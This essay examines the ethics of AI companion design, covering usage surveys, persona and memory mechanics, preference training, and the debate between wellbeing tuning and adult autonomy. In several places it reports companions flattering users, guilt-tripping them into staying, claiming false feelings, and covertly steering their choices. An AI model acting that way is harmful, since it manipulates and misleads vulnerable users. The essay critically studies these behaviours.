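# AI Companions and User Wellbeing: The Ethics of Designing Artificial Friends and Partners

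## What AI companions are and what they are tuned to do

An AI companion is a conversational AI that a person treats as a friend, confidant or partner, whether or not a company sells it as one. People tell companions about their day, ask them for marriage advice, vent to them and flirt with them. Companions run on large language models, programs that have learned from a very large amount of text how to continue the text they are given, which lets them converse about nearly anything.

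People grew attached to much cruder programs than today's AI companions. Between 1964 and 1966, Joseph Weizenbaum at MIT wrote ELIZA, which imitated a psychotherapist using a few scripted rules. His secretary had watched him work on it for months and knew it was a program, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) retells the story to show how little it takes for people to grow attached. A machine has to give social cues, such as greetings and jokes, and seem to be the source of its messages rather than a channel for someone else's, like a telephone. It doesn't have to be clever or pass for human. A language model with a name and a consistent manner easily meets both requirements.

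### Companion apps and general assistants

Some companies build AI products specifically for companionship. Replika lets each user shape the looks and personality of an "AI companion who cares", and Character.AI offers a cast of characters, many of them modelled on fiction or celebrities. Shevlin, in *All too human?*, calls such products "Social AI", meaning conversational AI whose primary purpose is to meet social needs such as companionship and romance. His definition excludes ChatGPT. He calls the tutors, therapy bots and general assistants that people come to rely on for company "indirect" social AI, and warns that rules aimed at companion products may miss them. He also thought ChatGPT badly suited to a lasting relationship because it could process so little of a long dialogue at once. That was fair at the time, but general assistants can now carry notes about a user from one conversation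 to the next, and little technical difference remains between them and companion products.

*AI Companions*, a set of recommendations by Polgar and Ferentinos from the organisation All Tech Is Human, defines companions by use instead, and counts any system "designed or utilized" for emotional or social interaction. The drawback is that nobody can tell from a list of products which ones are companions, since the same program can be both a search engine and a confidant. This is still the more useful definition, because most companionship takes place on products that nobody markets for it.

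### How many people use them

The best evidence for that comes from Britain. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of a census-representative sample of 2,028 UK adults, taken before a month-long trial. In the past year, 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support, 8% weekly and 4% daily. Most used general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT (68%), while 5% had used a dedicated companion product. These are probably percentages of that 33%, because the chart of the same survey in the AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* gives product types only for people who reported some companionship use. If so, fewer than 2% of adults had used a dedicated app. The 33% may itself be a little high, since participants had volunteered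 for a study of conversations with an AI and were presumably keener on chatbots than most people.

US estimates of AI companion use vary widely with the wording of the question. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), based on a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults, found that 4% used chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice. Among adults under 30, the shares were 7% and 20%, according to Pew Research Center's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026). Using data collected three months later, *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, put the figure at 27% of adult internet users, but it counted anyone who had used a language model in the previous six months for any of seven purposes, including amusement. Only 31% of that group, or about 8% of adult internet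 users, considered their chatbot a friend, which is much closer to Pew's range.

The Elon and Pew researchers found the same products in use. In the Elon group, 83% had used ChatGPT and 8% had used Character.AI, compared with 44% and 3% of all US adults, according to Pew.

Survey results for young people vary even more widely. Polgar and Ferentinos cite research by Common Sense Media, an American organisation that studies children's media, in which 72% of teenagers had used an AI companion. *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support* (Silberling, 2026) reports a Pew survey in which 12% used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 16% for casual conversation. These surveys cannot be measuring the same thing. In the broadest recent survey, Gallup's of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, a third had used AI as a companion, according to *Massive New Study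 Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026). *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts) found that 31% of British adults who regularly use language models turn to them for personal and emotional support.

Occasional emotional use is therefore common, at least among young people and people who already use chatbots. Daily emotional use is much rarer, at a few percent of adults in the British figures.

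### What shapes a companion's replies

The simplest way to give a companion a persona is through written instructions that the developer places before every conversation, usually out of the user's sight. They might describe a character called Maya who teases, loves old films and is always glad when the user comes back. The model continues the text it receives, so it replies in Maya's voice. Developers can also build a persona in more deeply by training the model on examples of how the character talks. Users shape the persona too. In the Elon survey, 28% of companion users had given their chatbot instructions on how to treat them, and 19% had named it.

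AI companions remember users mostly through software that saves notes or old messages, selects those relevant to the present conversation and adds them to the text the model receives. Conversations do not normally change the model itself. If a user mentions a job interview on Monday, the companion can start Thursday's conversation by asking how it went. In their essay on socioaffective alignment, Kirk and colleagues list three features of close human relationships: each party's behaviour affects the other, neither party could be replaced by a stranger, and past interactions shape later ones. They expect memory and personalisation to make relationships with an AI seem to have all three. Memory alone may not be enough, though, since giving the model access to past chats changed most outcomes very little in the later British trial.

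Training on human preferences goes deeper, because it changes the model. The usual recipe starts with two replies to the same message. A person, either a paid rater or an ordinary user, picks the better one. Once they have many thousands of such choices, engineers train a second program, the reward model, to predict them. It gives each reply a number r, and the engineers adjust it until its scores fit the choices people made, on the assumption that

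probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two replies have equal scores, the judge is equally likely to prefer either one, and if reply A leads by one point, the judge prefers it about 73% of the time. Next, the language model writes many new replies, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring replies more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Some developers skip the separate reward model, and some replace the human judge with another AI that applies written guidelines, but the language model still learns to write what the judges preferred.

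Training on people's choices between replies can encourage companion-like behaviour even when friendship is not an explicit goal. If people tend to pick the warmer of two replies, training rewards warmth. If they tend to pick the reply that takes their side, it rewards agreement, which can lead to sycophancy, meaning flattery or agreement beyond what is true or good for the user. Replies are also judged one exchange at a time, while a companion's user may come back every night for a year. Kirk and colleagues suspect that this mismatch helps explain a rise in relationship-seeking across 100 models released from 2023 to 2025. Relationship-seeking is behaviour that builds a bond, such as claimed feelings, self-disclosure and signs of investment in the user. They had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 grade each model on it from 1 to 10, and scores rose by almost a point a year. General assistants have therefore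 been becoming more like companion apps in manner, although the trend does not establish the cause.

A further difficulty with treating preferences as the standard is that a companion someone talks to every day may change what that person wants, including how much they want a companion. Engineers who train on people's preferences generally assume that these are settled in advance and don't change during the conversation. Kirk, Gabriel and their co-authors coined "socioaffective alignment" for the aim that such changes suggest, an AI that serves its user's psychological needs while the two influence each other over time.

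After releasing a companion, a company can keep tuning it through product tests. It gives a random share of users a changed version, compares the two groups on some measure for a few days or weeks, and keeps whichever version scores better. Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of people on the old version are still active after a month, compared with 41% on a new version that ends more of its replies with a personal question. That difference could easily be due to chance with three thousand users in each group, but not with half a million, so a company with enough users can detect it and keep the new version. After fifty such tests, the product may be extremely good at bringing people back, even though no one at the company decided to make it hard to leave.

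In the Elon survey, 27% of companion users said that their chatbot at times wants to keep them talking, and 35% said that it agrees with them too much. These impressions cannot show what any company was measuring.

### Engagement, ratings and wellbeing scores

How an AI companion behaves depends heavily on the measure it is tuned to improve. An engagement metric records how much people use a product, such as the minutes they spend, the messages they send or the days they return. A user rating is a person's judgement of a reply or conversation, given at the time, such as a thumbs-up. A wellbeing score is a number from a questionnaire about how a person feels or how their life is going.

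Suppose a man who lives alone writes to his AI companion at midnight. He can't sleep, and nobody has called him all week. A company tuning for engagement would keep the reply that opens a long conversation, perhaps one in which the companion claims to have been hoping he would write and asks about the last time he felt close to someone. He may still be typing at two. A company tuning for ratings would keep the reply he likes best when he reads it, which would probably sympathize and partly agree with him, telling him that it sounds painful, that he deserves better, and that his friends ought to have called. A company that instead compared questionnaires its users filled in a month later might well end up with a companion that is kind for a few minutes, suggests messaging his sister in the morning, and lets him go to bed.

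The replies will not always differ this neatly. Sympathy may let him sleep, and a companion he dislikes will do nothing for his wellbeing because he will delete it. The timing of the questionnaire also matters, since a score taken the next morning could easily favour the sympathetic reply over the sensible one. Still, how people feel after a chat can differ from how they think their life is going. In the Elon survey, 77% of companion users said they often or sometimes feel better after talking to AI. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report in *Americans and AI 2026* that when Pew asked adults in general about longer-run effects, few thought that chatbots made a difference to their happiness or their relationships. The groups differ, and about half of Pew's respondents never use a chatbot, so the comparison is only suggestive.

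Some measures are also easier to collect than others, which probably influences what companies do more than any theory does. Companies can collect engagement data automatically from every user. A rating requires a tap, which most people won't bother with. For a wellbeing score, people have to complete a questionnaire at least twice, weeks apart, and even then nobody can trace a change in the score to one reply among several hundred. A company can, however, compare whole versions of a companion over a month. Kirk, Davidson and their co-authors ran such a comparison and detected no gain in psychological health from the versions that people found more engaging and likeable.

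### What wellbeing might be

A wellbeing score is a good target only to the extent that it measures wellbeing accurately, and philosophers disagree about what wellbeing is. They usually sort the answers into three theories.

**Hedonism** is the view that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and lacks suffering, and that everything else is valuable only as a means to this. On this view, the comfort the man gets at midnight is good for him if it feels good and doesn't deprive him of greater pleasure later, no matter who or what provides it.

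**Desire satisfaction** theories hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want, often with the proviso that they would still want it if they were well informed and thinking clearly. If a user wants to talk about his week, a companion may be enough, but if he wants somebody to care about him and software cannot care, he doesn't get what he wants, no matter how content he feels.

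According to **objective list** theories, several things are good for a person whether or not that person wants or enjoys them. These commonly include friendship, knowledge, achievement and pleasure. On this view, the man could be cheerful, want nothing more, and still be missing something important.

Most wellbeing questionnaires ask about feelings or satisfaction, so hedonists have more reason to treat a high score as evidence of a good life than people who hold an objective-list theory of wellbeing. This is one reason people who accept the same data disagree about companions. Some want developers to tune companions to raise measured wellbeing, because developers would then at least be aiming at the user's good rather than tuning for engagement to benefit the company. Others would let adults judge for themselves what company to keep. A third group would limit AI companionship or reject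 it altogether.

Some of the disagreement about AI companions is about evidence. People disagree about how months of training on what users like affects a companion and its user, and whether companions ease loneliness or take up time that users would have spent with other people. Other questions are harder to settle by experiment. If researchers survey a man who uses a companion but not his sister, it is unclear whether his score can reflect what the siblings are worth to each other. People also disagree about whether an AI can be a friend or romantic partner at all, when it is wrong to depend on one, and what its maker owes in those cases.

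## The case for tuning companions to raise users' measured wellbeing

One view is that a companion should be good for the person who uses it, and that the best way to find out whether it is good for them is to ask how their life is going. Step by step, the argument is:

1. People should judge a companion by how its users' lives go.
2. Validated questionnaires track how lives go well enough to guide design.
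3. Developers already tune every companion for something, usually engagement.
4. Many lonely people have no better option at hand.

Conclusion: developers should make their users' wellbeing the target.

Philosophers call this kind of argument welfarist because it rests on how well people's lives go rather than on rights or promises. All four premises are plausible, but they support some readings of "the target" much better than others.

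### Who makes the argument

In the Gradient essay *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing*, the AI researcher Joel Lehman and the coach Amanda Ngo complain that people talk about "beneficial AI" without saying what the benefit is. They argue that "human benefit ultimately must ground out in the lived experience of humans", and that education, democracy and economic growth matter because of how they affect that experience. They read widely on theories of wellbeing and admit that they never worked out which is right, but they think AI developers can manage without knowing, since most people agree on many of the ingredients, such as close relationships, engaging work and a sense of growth.

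They write that companion apps like Replika "may be unavoidable even as they make us squeamish", and may help some users while harming others. They suggest that a companion could teach people the social skills they need to find human company, or come with strong guarantees that it serves the user's interests. They also propose services to help people give up companions that have become obstacles in their lives.

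Eugenia Kuyda, who founded Replika, is hopeful about companions done well and alarmed about companions done badly. In a TED talk from January 2025, she called them "potentially the most dangerous tech that humans ever created". *The Quest for Connection in AI Companions* (Baggot, 2025) quotes the line to criticize the industry. According to TED's summary of Kuyda's *Can AI companions help heal loneliness?*, she wants happiness and flourishing, rather than clicks and screen time, to drive an AI's success.

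In the Masters of Scale interview *Replika is building your next friend*, Kuyda proposes building companions around what she calls "the human flourishing metric." Such a companion would point out that the user hasn't talked to a friend for a couple of months and suggest sending a note. She argues that a companion built for engagement would resemble the relationships people can't stop thinking about, which are usually unhealthy. Replika used to focus mostly on happiness, she says, but a person in mourning can be unhappy and still flourish. She also wants users to pay for companions, eventually through donations based on how much the companion helped, because otherwise the company's incentives diverge from the user's good.

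Kuyda sells companions, so she has a commercial reason to talk about flourishing. In the interview, she doesn't say which questions would make up the metric or report any scores. She describes Replika's training data as including a large collection of conversations that make people feel better, which sounds closer to a user rating than to a measure of flourishing. She credits the idea of flourishing to research at Harvard, but Harvard University researchers who study flourishing want developers to "entirely discontinue the development of relational chatbots" because they expect long-term damage to human relationships.

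### Do the premises hold?

The first premise holds for companions because company is itself part of a good life for most people. The same isn't true of novels or kitchen knives, which we don't judge by their owners' life satisfaction. If someone uses a companion because he is lonely and ends up lonelier, the product has failed at its purpose, even if he enjoyed the conversations. On a podcast from the Ryan Institute on Complexity, Pat Pataranutaporn of MIT similarly argues that people should evaluate AI in general by how well it improves human lives.

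The premise needs two qualifications. Lonely people seek out companions, so a low average wellbeing score among users is weak evidence that companions harm them. The relevant measure is the difference the companion makes. *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) builds this into a measure called Return on Flourishing, the change in flourishing divided by the resources spent to produce it. The premise also leaves out effects on other people. If a husband is happier because he now confides in an AI instead of his wife, her loss should count too. Users' wellbeing is therefore a large part of how we should judge a companion, but not all of it.

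Decades of psychological research support the second premise. Researchers call a questionnaire validated once they have shown that its answers are reasonably stable and agree with other signs of what it is meant to measure. On the Satisfaction With Life Scale, for instance, people rate how far they agree with five statements, such as "I am satisfied with my life". *Positive AI* (2023) draws on this research to argue that developers could make wellbeing an objective for AI systems, and cites IEEE 7010, an engineering standard for assessing a system's effects on wellbeing.

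A questionnaire reveals little about any one person's wellbeing, because answers vary with sleep, weather and the week's news. Most of that noise cancels out over thousands of people, so developers can use a survey to detect whether one version of a companion left its users slightly worse off than another. Outsiders also need to see the results. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* (2020) describes a platform that used panels of users to find out which interactions were meaningful and tried to turn their answers into wellbeing metrics, but did not publish its evaluation.

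People often state the third premise with more confidence than the evidence allows. The Center for Humane Technology's *Echo Chambers of One* (2025) describes companion bots as "designed to maximize user engagement", but companies rarely publish what they tune for. Some indirect evidence comes from a Harvard Business School analysis of 1,200 farewells to companions, reported in Shaqeel's *AI Companionship I* (2025). In 43% of them, the companion responded with guilt-tripping or some other emotional pressure to stay. Tuning for engagement would produce this behavior, but a model could also have learned it from human writing.

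The argument needs only the weaker claim that every developer picks some measure, that the choice shapes the companion, and that the measure is seldom the user's wellbeing. No setting is neutral, since a developer who picks no other measure still relies on what the raters liked. But a developer could tune a companion to follow each user's own instructions, rather than for engagement or wellbeing, and the third premise gives no reason against that.

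### How much loneliness adds to the case

The World Health Organization commission's report *From loneliness to social connection* (2025) estimates that one in six people worldwide felt lonely between 2014 and 2023, and attributes 871,000 deaths a year to loneliness. Teenagers and young adults are the loneliest age group, at 17–21%, and the rate in low-income countries (24%) is about twice that in rich ones (11%). Lonely people are also twice as likely to become depressed. These figures don't measure how many people would be better off with software for company.

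Better options than AI companions exist, but they are hard to get to people. WHO lists volunteers who regularly visit isolated people, peer-support groups, social skills training, and cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps people change how they think and has shown strong results against loneliness. Only eight countries had national policies on social connection, and volunteers won't visit at midnight when someone can't sleep. WHO sees a growing role for chatbots in delivering help, especially to people who can't leave home, but says more research must establish which ones help and which may harm.

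AI companions may help prevent some suicides. Shaqeel cites a study of 1,006 students who used Replika, thirty of whom said it had curbed their suicidal thoughts and helped them avoid suicide. These self-reports can't show what would have happened without the app. But if even a few of the thirty were right, taking companions away from people like them would do terrible harm.

Still, the people with the fewest alternatives may not benefit most from companions. Baggot expects those with strong social networks to gain more, because friends can correct a companion's bad advice. *The Rise of AI Companions: Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025), a study of Character.AI users, found that the link between use and wellbeing depended on why people used chatbots, how intensely they used them, and how much support they had offline. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found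 that heavier users tended to remain heavier users, and that this sustained use was associated with slightly lower wellbeing later. These findings are correlational, and unhappy people may use companions more.

Loneliness is also an imperfect measure of success. WHO defines it as a painful mismatch between the relationships people have and the ones they want or need. A companion could shrink that mismatch by helping someone make friends or by getting the person used to wanting fewer, and the loneliness score might improve equally either way. But social isolation, meaning having few relationships or little contact, can harm health even in people who don't feel lonely.

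So the fourth premise shows only that a great many people could end up relying on companions, not that companions are good for lonely people. That possibility makes it more important to tune companions well.

### Which quantity, and how much of it

People who want to tune companions for wellbeing have at least three quantities in mind. Momentary happiness is how someone feels right now, and life satisfaction is how they judge their life overall. Flourishing covers several areas of life. The version Tyler VanderWeele developed at Harvard, which Ruan and colleagues extend, has six: happiness and life satisfaction, physical and mental health, a sense of meaning, character, relationships, and financial security.

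The choice of measure affects how the companion behaves. A woman looking after her dying mother might be in a low mood most days and rate her life as middling, yet find more meaning in these months than in any others. A companion tuned for mood will distract her, and perhaps encourage her to visit less. A flourishing score at least gives some weight to the meaning she finds and to her relationship with her mother.

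A broad score can hide losses in one area behind gains in another. Ruan and colleagues express overall flourishing as a weighted sum, with weights that add up to one. If the score covers only mood and relationships, each rated out of ten and weighted equally, someone who starts at 5 on both has an average of 5. If a companion then raises her mood to 9 while her relationships fall to 1, the average is still 5, so the overall score shows no change.

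One remedy is to multiply the scores instead of adding them. The geometric mean of 9 and 1 (the square root of their product) is 3, while their ordinary average is 5, so the low score counts for more. Ruan and colleagues point to a test of AI replies, the Flourishing AI Benchmark, which uses a geometric mean for this reason, and they want safeguards against unacceptable losses in any single area. The simplest safeguard is a minimum score for every area, such as 4. A 1 for friendships would then be a failure even if the user was cheerful.

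Keeping users above a minimum level of wellbeing is also a more modest goal than maximising it. A developer who wants to maximise wellbeing always has a reason to intervene a bit more, and needs a questionnaire precise enough to distinguish a very good life from a slightly better one. Maintaining a minimum only requires recognising when people are doing badly. That is easier to measure and much easier to agree on, since people with very different ideas of the best life can agree that despair and isolation are bad.

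However, the floor can't be one fixed number, because many lonely people start below it. A better rule would be that no group of users should end up clearly worse off than similar people who didn't use the companion. Developers would get no credit under this rule for making a contented person happier, which seems an acceptable drawback.

### Training objective, release test and monitor

A developer can use a wellbeing score in three ways. As a **training objective**, the score, or a prediction of it, is the reward that the model is trained to increase. As a **release test**, it helps the company decide whether to ship a new version. Volunteers use either the old version or the new one, and the company compares their questionnaires some weeks later, holding the new version back if its users do clearly worse. As a **monitor**, it helps the company detect problems after release. The company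 keeps surveying a sample of users, and staff investigate when scores fall.

Ruan and colleagues give the training objective its plainest form:

R = αΠ + βF

Here R is the reward, Π is profit, engagement or some other output, F is flourishing, and α and β set how much each counts. They would like β to grow as AI makes society richer, but they say their measure is not ready to serve alone as a reward function because nobody has calibrated the weights or tested the framework in the field.

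*We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, a position paper by Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), gives the most detailed plan for training. It describes a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable reply once, but repeating it over several weeks can delay an honest look at the situation. A rater who sees one reply at a time has no reason to rate it lower.

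They suggest three replacements for that rater's judgement, from least to most expensive. Developers could score each reply for habits that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as helping the user live with uncertainty. They could train a second model to predict from part of a conversation how things will eventually turn out, and use its predictions as the reward. Or they could survey users later and train directly on which conversations led to less regret. But Anderson and colleagues want follow-up surveys to be used first for evaluation, and for training only "where validated".

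That caution is right, because the main objections to wellbeing scores do far more damage to training than to testing or monitoring.

A wellbeing score collected a month later can't show which replies to reward in training, but it can be used in a release test, which only compares whole versions. The effects may be small, but a large enough sample can detect them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one-twentieth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how much people's scores vary), a company needs about 6,300 people on each version. That is easy for a product with millions of users but probably out of reach for a small start-up.

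Gaps in the questionnaire also matter less in a release test than in training. Suppose it has no question about autonomy. Lehman and Ngo worry that optimising such a measure could produce paternalistic systems that "make us happy" by reducing our agency. Training would favour replies that do this if they raised the score, along with any other way of gaming it. A release test with the same gap would miss a loss of autonomy, but it wouldn't cause one.

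This is why Lehman and Ngo say that "we do not want measures to be direct optimization targets". They prefer many measures, covering what a model can do, how it behaves, how people use it and how it affects them. For autonomy, a developer might check whether the model can work out what someone is trying to achieve, whether it asks questions instead of just giving answers, whether people use it to practise social skills or grow attached to its persona, and whether they later feel more in charge of their lives. Lehman and Ngo do support some training for wellbeing, for example on therapists' judgements of replies. The target is then the therapist's judgement, which has its own biases, and the user's questionnaire remains an independent check.

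Timing is a bigger problem for the release test. *Developing and Evaluating a Design Method for Positive Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that wellbeing changes slowly while AI optimisation is rapid. A month-long test won't catch harm that takes a year to build up, and few companies will wait a year before every update. A monitor can catch this slower harm, but scores may also fall because of a recession or a dark January, so the company needs a comparison group, such as people who stayed on an older version. The users who are doing worst may also stop answering.

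Anderson and colleagues would monitor conversations as well as surveys, looking for repeated reassurance-seeking, rising distress, lost sleep, or reliance on the AI for ordinary decisions. This would catch problems sooner but intrude more on users' privacy. Baggot, a Catholic ethicist who is far more hostile to artificial intimacy than Kuyda, also wants compliance tests, outside auditors and real-time detection of harm. People can support this kind of monitoring without liking companions or agreeing on what makes a life good.

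A company can still spoil a release test by using it too often. If it builds fifty versions and always keeps the one with the highest wellbeing score, it is optimising for the score, only more slowly. The test works best if versions simply pass or fail, and if the questions change from time to time and the companion's designers don't see them in advance.

The original argument mostly holds, but it supports a narrower conclusion. Existing questionnaires are good enough to detect when a companion is making its users' lives worse, though nobody has yet shown that they are adequate for training one.

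### Hedonism and meddling

Most supporters of the welfarist view explicitly reject the idea that machines should just keep people in a pleasant mood, though critics sometimes call the view crude hedonism. Kuyda's point about mourning is one example of this. Anderson and colleagues also give the examples of a woman in labour, who can be in severe pain and extremely happy, and a smoker who enjoys a habit he despises. They define wellbeing in terms of how someone's life goes over the longer run, without committing to any one philosophical theory.

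The charge has more force against Lehman and Ngo, who write that what ultimately matters is "the psychological experience of humans". They count meaning and growth as well as pleasure, but this won't satisfy anyone who thinks that Robert Nozick's experience machine, which supplies perfect but simulated experiences, would leave out something important. A welfarist can avoid the problem by treating the score as evidence of a good life rather than its definition, just as a doctor treats temperature as evidence of health.

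The bigger danger is probably that the view becomes hedonistic in practice. A company that sets out to measure flourishing could easily end up tracking how people feel after a chat, because mood is easy to ask about and changes quickly, while character and friendship are harder to ask about and change slowly.

The other objection is that a companion's maker shouldn't try to make users happier when nobody asked it to. Kuyda's proposals show why people might object. She thinks a companion should sometimes tell a user to drop a friend who is bad for him, but the companion would presumably have heard only the user's side of the story.

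Anderson and colleagues reply that users should be the ones to request wellbeing tuning. They want companies to offer at least one wellbeing mode that people can switch on, and to let each user choose whether the AI acts as a concierge that follows instructions, a collaborator that thinks things through, or a coach that pushes back. The AI would briefly explain any pushback, and the user could overrule it. Anderson and colleagues concede that defaults and labels would still influence people's choices. Another weakness is that the people who most need a coach may well choose the concierge.

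Release tests and monitors are less of a problem because they don't require the companion to manage anyone's life. A company that withholds a version because it left volunteers worse off is acting roughly like a toy maker that checks its paint for lead. But the company needs people to answer personal questions, so taking part should be voluntary, and it shouldn't use their answers to sell them things.

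The hard case is a user who wants to keep a companion that the company thinks is bad for him. Replika has faced something similar. After complaints about overtly sexual chatbots, the company made safety updates, and Kuyda says many users were distressed because their companions no longer seemed like the same characters. She spoke to hundreds of them by phone, and Replika began letting people go back to earlier versions. A company that aimed only to maximise wellbeing scores would have no reason to offer that choice unless it raised the scores.

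## The case for leaving the choice of companion to adults

On the autonomy view, Replika users who want their old companions back should be allowed to have them. Autonomy here means a person's authority over his own life. An adult who knows what an AI companion is may choose any companion he likes, including one he loves or relies on every day, and he doesn't have to show that it improves his wellbeing. The view holds that when a choice mostly affects the person making it, the choice is his even if he is making a mistake, so the argument doesn't depend on companions being good for people.

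### Mill's principle and intimate choices

John Stuart Mill made the classic case for leaving adults to run their own lives in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that society may compel an adult only to prevent harm to others, and that "his own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant." An adult usually knows his own circumstances better than officials or neighbours do, and he cares more about how his life turns out. Mill also expected majorities that interfere in private life to enforce little more than their own tastes. He had no objection to warning people, arguing with them or pleading with them. On his principle, a widower's friends may tell him that saying goodnight to a chatbot is a mistake, but they may not have the chatbot taken away.

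Some of what users do affects other people. One woman interviewed for *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (2026) held a marriage ceremony with her AI partner and avoids wearing the ring when her husband is at home. Her husband has a fair complaint about the secrecy. But Mill didn't count every hurt feeling as a harm that justifies force, and a husband who knew about the AI and merely disliked it would have a weaker complaint.

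Choices about love have a further claim to protection, because they matter deeply to the people who make them and because outsiders have a poor record of judging them. Sixteen American states still banned interracial marriage when the Supreme Court struck down the bans in *Loving v. Virginia* in 1967. The American Psychiatric Association classed homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973. Many educated people were confident that these relationships were bad for those in them. People with AI partners now face similarly confident judgments. Interviewees in *Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) say that Reddit users who suggest a companion may be more than a machine are told "you're mentally ill, go touch grass".

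The historical argument, that outsiders have wrongly condemned couples before, is weaker than it looks. Those couples were two people who each had a claim to be left alone, whereas people dispute whether an AI can be a partner at all. People also remember the relationships that outsiders wrongly condemned better than the ones they rightly worried about, and respect for the privacy of marriage long protected violent husbands. The history is a good reason to distrust disgust and ask for evidence of harm, but it can't show that any particular relationship is fine.

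### What users say about their choice

The interviews in *Digital Companionship* (2025) include a 40-year-old woman whose chronic disability makes it hard for her to leave home. She values her Replika's stability: "It's probably not going to reject me." A divorced 43-year-old man, who has no diagnosis but is sure he has mild autism, likes being able to talk without a social mask. Another divorced man, who is 52, calls himself married to his Replika and takes her for walks in the park on his phone. He says it still isn't the same as holding hands with a human, so he seems to understand what he has chosen.

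Lee and colleagues interviewed thirteen people with AI companions. Eight volunteered that they were neurodivergent, with ADHD or autism, and six described past trauma, including the loss of loved ones. One called the AI relationship "the most healing one that I had until now". Another loved a companion and had no problem knowing that "he doesn't love me back".

Bereaved people also turn to companions. *With Friends Like These* (Lott and Hasselberger, 2025) argues against AI friendship, but opens by quoting John Tattersal, who has lost most of his blood relatives and says he loves his Replika "like she was human". The quotation comes from a testimonial on Replika's website, and the company has an incentive to choose favorable ones.

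People who agree to talk about their companions probably like them more than most users do, so these accounts are poor evidence of typical effects. The same problem affects *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), which analysed 1,506 posts from a Reddit forum for people with AI partners. It found no mention of harm in 71% of them and reports of emotional dependency or addiction in 9.5%. But the autonomy view can hold even if companions aren't good for the typical user, as long as some adults understand what they are choosing and have reasons of their own. Several of these people clearly do. A wellbeing score could easily miss those reasons, since someone might value never being rejected without becoming more satisfied with life overall.

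### Steering people for their own good

Paternalism means interfering with someone's choices for that person's own good. Suppose two companies adjust their AI companions without telling anyone. The first makes its companion sound hurt when users leave, because it has found that this keeps them longer. The second wants its users to see more of other people, so it makes its companion slightly duller after ten at night and warmer whenever they mention a friend, and the users' wellbeing scores rise.

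The first company exploits its users while the second helps them, and that is a real moral difference. But both override the user by deciding how he should spend his evening, using a method that works best if he doesn't notice it.

A defender of wellbeing tuning could rightly reply that no setting is neutral, so a companion will always influence its users somehow, but the company doesn't have to keep that influence secret. It could announce that the companion will encourage users to see friends, and let them switch this off. The opt-in wellbeing modes that Anderson and colleagues propose would meet this demand, and so would most release tests.

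The two views conflict when a user has heard the case for a healthier companion and still says no. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) asks whether an AI tutor, therapist or caregiver should override a user's wishes for the user's own good. People who go to therapists have agreed to some pushback in advance, because they go partly to hear things they don't want to hear, but someone who only wanted an AI boyfriend hasn't agreed to that.

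Users seem to mind losing the choice of companion, separately from losing the companion itself. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users demanded GPT-4o back, and the company restored it within days. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 posts from the protest. In one, a user compared the company to a "tyrant parent yanking the plate away". Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to use the language of rights (27.7% against 14.9%). Posts that explicitly complained of that loss were not significantly more likely to express grief or attachment. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so we can't tell from them how most users felt. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) found that just under 10% of a much larger collection of 57,419 posts were mainly about user rights and the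 governance of AI.

Mill's principle supports these protesters' freedom to choose a companion, but it doesn't give them a right to have a company keep supplying it, just as freedom of the press doesn't oblige anyone to keep printing a favourite magazine. If OpenAI owed its users more notice or continued access, that must be because of how it had encouraged them to rely on the model.

Mill's principle bears more directly on China, where rules for companion services took effect on July 15, 2026. They forbid companies to design services that induce emotional dependence or replace real relationships, whatever the user's age. Fu (2026) reports in *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent shut down companion services to comply. Li Linlin, 24, lost an AI boyfriend with whom she had exchanged about 700,000 words over two years.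 "It was like we were forced to be separated by our parents," she said. Another woman suspected that the government wanted women to have more children, which on Mill's view would not justify interfering.

The rules also contain milder measures. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) describes reminders after two hours of continuous use and pop-up messages when a service detects signs of dependence. Mill could have accepted both, since they leave the decision with the user. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026) attributes much of the disruption to vague rules and hurried compliance by the largest companies. China's experience is therefore better evidence against broad bans on "dependence" than against regulation in general.

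### When a choice is informed

Mill thought it permissible to stop a man from stepping onto an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. The autonomy view likewise applies only to people who know roughly what they are getting into. For AI companions, this requires companies to disclose that the partner is an AI, be honest about its memory and feelings, make it easy to leave, and limit use to adults.

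Disclosure is the easiest condition to meet. California requires operators to tell users that they are talking to an AI whenever a reasonable person might think otherwise, and China requires operators to tell every user. Most people in romantic relationships with chatbots already know that their partner is an AI.

Honesty about memory and feelings is harder. A companion that promises never to forget a user is misleading them, because its memory is a set of saved notes that the company can delete. If it claims to have missed them all day when the program did nothing between their messages, it gives them a false reason to come back. *Digital Companionship* reports that 27.7% of surveyed Replika users believed AI was already sentient, meaning able to have experiences such as happiness and suffering, compared with 8.9% of ChatGPT users. Nobody can settle for them whether AI is sentient, but a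 company shouldn't script its companion to give whichever answer sells subscriptions.

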